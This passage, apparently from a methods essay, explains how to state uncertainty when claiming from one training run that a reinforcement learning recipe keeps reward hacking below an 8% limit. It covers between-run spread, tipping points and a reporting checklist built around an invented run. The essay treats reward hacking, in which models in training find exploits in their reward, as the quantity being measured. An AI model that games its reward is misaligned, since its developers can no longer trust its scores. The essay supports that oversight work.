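| Nothing | 4% to 9% | 9% |
| Less than a factor of 2 | 4% to 10% | 10% |
| Less than a factor of 5 | 3% to 12% | 12% |
| Less than a factor of 10 | 2% to 18% | 14% |

The upper end of the interval doubles from the first row to the last, but the chance of exceeding 8% rises only from 9% to 14%, because a wider spread makes very low averages more plausible as well as very high ones. A developer can therefore get a fairly stable answer about whether the recipe is probably below the limit, but any estimate of how bad it could be mostly reflects the prior.

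The shape of the prior matters for the same reason. *Designing translational animal experiments by Bayesian MAP approaches* (2023) notes that a half-normal prior has a thinner tail than a half-t, so it puts less weight on very large spreads. Choosing the half-normal would lower the upper end of the interval without any new evidence.

Medicine partly solves this by taking priors for the spread from external evidence. *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application* provides such priors, and cites a finding that 75% of the meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews, a large collection of medical reviews, contained five or fewer studies. The nearest equivalent for language models is in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights that differed only in their starting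 weights, and published the standard deviations of their scores as a reference for others. These ranged from 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a test with about 10,000 questions, to 2.15 on COPA, which has 100. The spread stayed fairly constant during training, which is some reason to use the figures for longer runs. But they describe pretraining and ordinary test scores, so they are little help in estimating how often a reinforcement learning recipe leads to hacking.

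The model's interval also narrows if the developer assumes that the recipe average is the same at both scales, because the small runs then help to estimate that average. But average hacking rates often change with model size, so this would be a risky way to get below 8%.

### Whether to report an assumed spread

A developer could report the ±2.4 interval, which includes a between-run standard deviation that nobody has measured at full scale. Or the developer could report the within-run interval of ±1.4 and argue qualitatively that other runs would give similar results.

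Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists routinely model variation between participants but ignore variation between stimuli, tasks and research sites, even when they want their conclusions to cover other stimuli, tasks and sites. This can greatly inflate the rate of false findings. Gelman largely agrees in a blog post, *“The Generalizability Crisis” in the human sciences*, and recommends thinking of an experiment as one of many possible experiments, each with its own effect, even when the data come from only one. When a claim about a recipe rests on a single training run, this means including $\sigma_b$ in the interval. Leaving it out amounts to setting it to zero, which is almost certainly further from the truth than a rough estimate.

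Standard software can set the between-run part of the error to zero without anyone deciding to. The Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues published with their BERT models, resamples both the training seeds and the test examples. With a single run, every resample would contain that run, so the estimated between-run error would be zero.

The case for the narrower interval is that every part of it comes from the run itself. The wider one depends on small runs or on another paper's figures, and published figures vary so much that a developer could justify almost any width. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents tried to improve a model with 4 billion weights, most standard deviations across three training seeds were between one and three points, but they ranged from 0.7 to 6.9 depending on the agent and the subject. Developers who assume a spread usually assume a bell curve too, which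 would be badly wrong if some runs find an exploit and others don't. In a written argument, a developer can also include facts that a variance doesn't capture, such as having removed the files a hack depends on.

*Constraints on Generality (COG)* proposes that every empirical paper in psychology include such an argument, as a statement of which populations the findings apply to and why. For the invented run, the statement might limit the claim to runs of the same length on the same pool of tasks, and exclude larger models. *COG* also observes that readers assume the broadest generalisation when a paper doesn't set limits. A written statement may not prevent this, because people will copy "6.0% ± 1.4" into a slide without the paragraph that qualifies it.

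The within-run interval is right for a claim about the run. The wider interval is a better default for a claim about the recipe, provided the developer labels the assumed spread as an assumption and reports the within-run error separately, so that readers can substitute a spread they find more believable.

### How large a spread would overturn the conclusion

The developer can avoid choosing a value for a poorly known parameter by finding the value at which a substantive conclusion changes. *Tipping point analysis in network meta-analysis* calls this value the tipping point. To find it, the analyst repeats the analysis with the parameter fixed at each of a series of values. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* describes this approach as appealing when researchers struggle to specify the parameter.

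Here the calculation takes one line. The limit of 8% is 0.309 above the measured level in log-odds, and the within-run standard error is 0.131. The 95% interval for the recipe average just touches 8% when

$$1.96\sqrt{0.131^2 + \sigma_b^2} = 0.309 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma_b \approx 0.088$$

which is about 0.5 percentage points near a 6% rate. A weaker claim survives a larger spread:

| Claim | Between-run standard deviation that overturns it |
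|---|---|
| The 95% interval for the recipe average lies below 8% | 0.5 points |
| The 95% interval lies below 10% | 1.4 points |
| The recipe average has at least an 80% chance of being below 8% | 1.9 points |

The 10% in the second row is an example of a threshold chosen for its practical meaning. *Tipping point analysis for the between-arm correlation in an arm-based evidence synthesis* likewise uses a 15% or 30% change in an estimate to define a tipping point, and suggests that experts set such thresholds based on the clinical context.

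A tipping point is useful only if readers can judge whether the true value is likely to be beyond it. The small replicates put the spread at about 0.9 points, so the first claim fails, the second holds with some room, and the third holds unless the spread roughly doubles at full scale. *Correctness vs Efficiency* provides a comparison at 32 billion weights. Its standard deviations for resource-limit failures, converted through log-odds to a 6% rate, are about 0.5 points under the loose reward and 0.6 under the strict one, which is right at the first tipping point. Three runs per reward are too few to support the first claim, but they show that a spread that small isn't unreasonable.

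People who already know the tipping point may persuade themselves that it is implausible. *On the use of the not‐at‐random fully conditional specification (NARFCS) procedure*, a paper on missing medical data, therefore advises that neither the experts who judge plausibility nor the investigators who question them should know the tipping points in advance. The developer could ask colleagues what range of between-run spread they find plausible before anyone calculates the tipping point.

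### What to report

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation tool that reported results to three decimal places although nobody had repeated a run. It also cites earlier work in which researchers could present an ordinary fluctuation as a record result because they didn't have to report how they chose seeds, environments and checkpoints. A short list of facts lets readers check for both problems. The entries below are invented, as is the run.

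| Item | Entry for the invented run |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Recipe: average hacking rate on the plateau, on this set of test prompts |
| Number of runs | One at full scale, five small replicates |
| Restarts and changes during the run | One restart after a machine fault; no change to data, reward or settings |
| Checkpoint spacing | 50 checkpoints, 100 steps apart |
| Effective sample size | About 2.6, from a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours |
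| Source of the between-run value | Small replicates, 1.0 points; not measured at full scale |
| Signals examined | Hacking rate, chosen before the run; 11 others logged but not tested |
| Runs discarded | None at full scale; one small run replaced after a disk failure |

The first step is to identify the kind of claim, because it determines which errors count. NIST, the US standards institute, likewise distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from generalized accuracy, and says the two need different methods to measure their uncertainty. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that also split the variance into its sources, which gives readers the separate figures they need to redo the calculation.

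The developer should obtain the between-run value early, even though it appears late in the list. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* advises running the seed control before comparing recipes, so that they know which differences are too small to interpret.

Wording can undo all of this. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* imagines two titles for one brain-imaging result. In the first, a region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second, although the experiment may support only the first. A poor sentence about the invented run makes the same leap:

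> Across 50 checkpoints, our recipe holds reward hacking at 6.0% ± 0.3%, well below the 8% limit.

A corrected version takes more space:

In one full-scale run, hacking averaged 6.0% over the plateau, with a within-run standard error of 0.74 points. We have not measured how much full-scale runs vary. If they vary as much as our five small replicates (a standard deviation of about 1.0 points), the 95% interval for the recipe's average across runs is 4% to 9%. That average is probably below 8%, but we could claim this with 95% confidence only if the standard deviation between full-scale runs were below 0.5 points.
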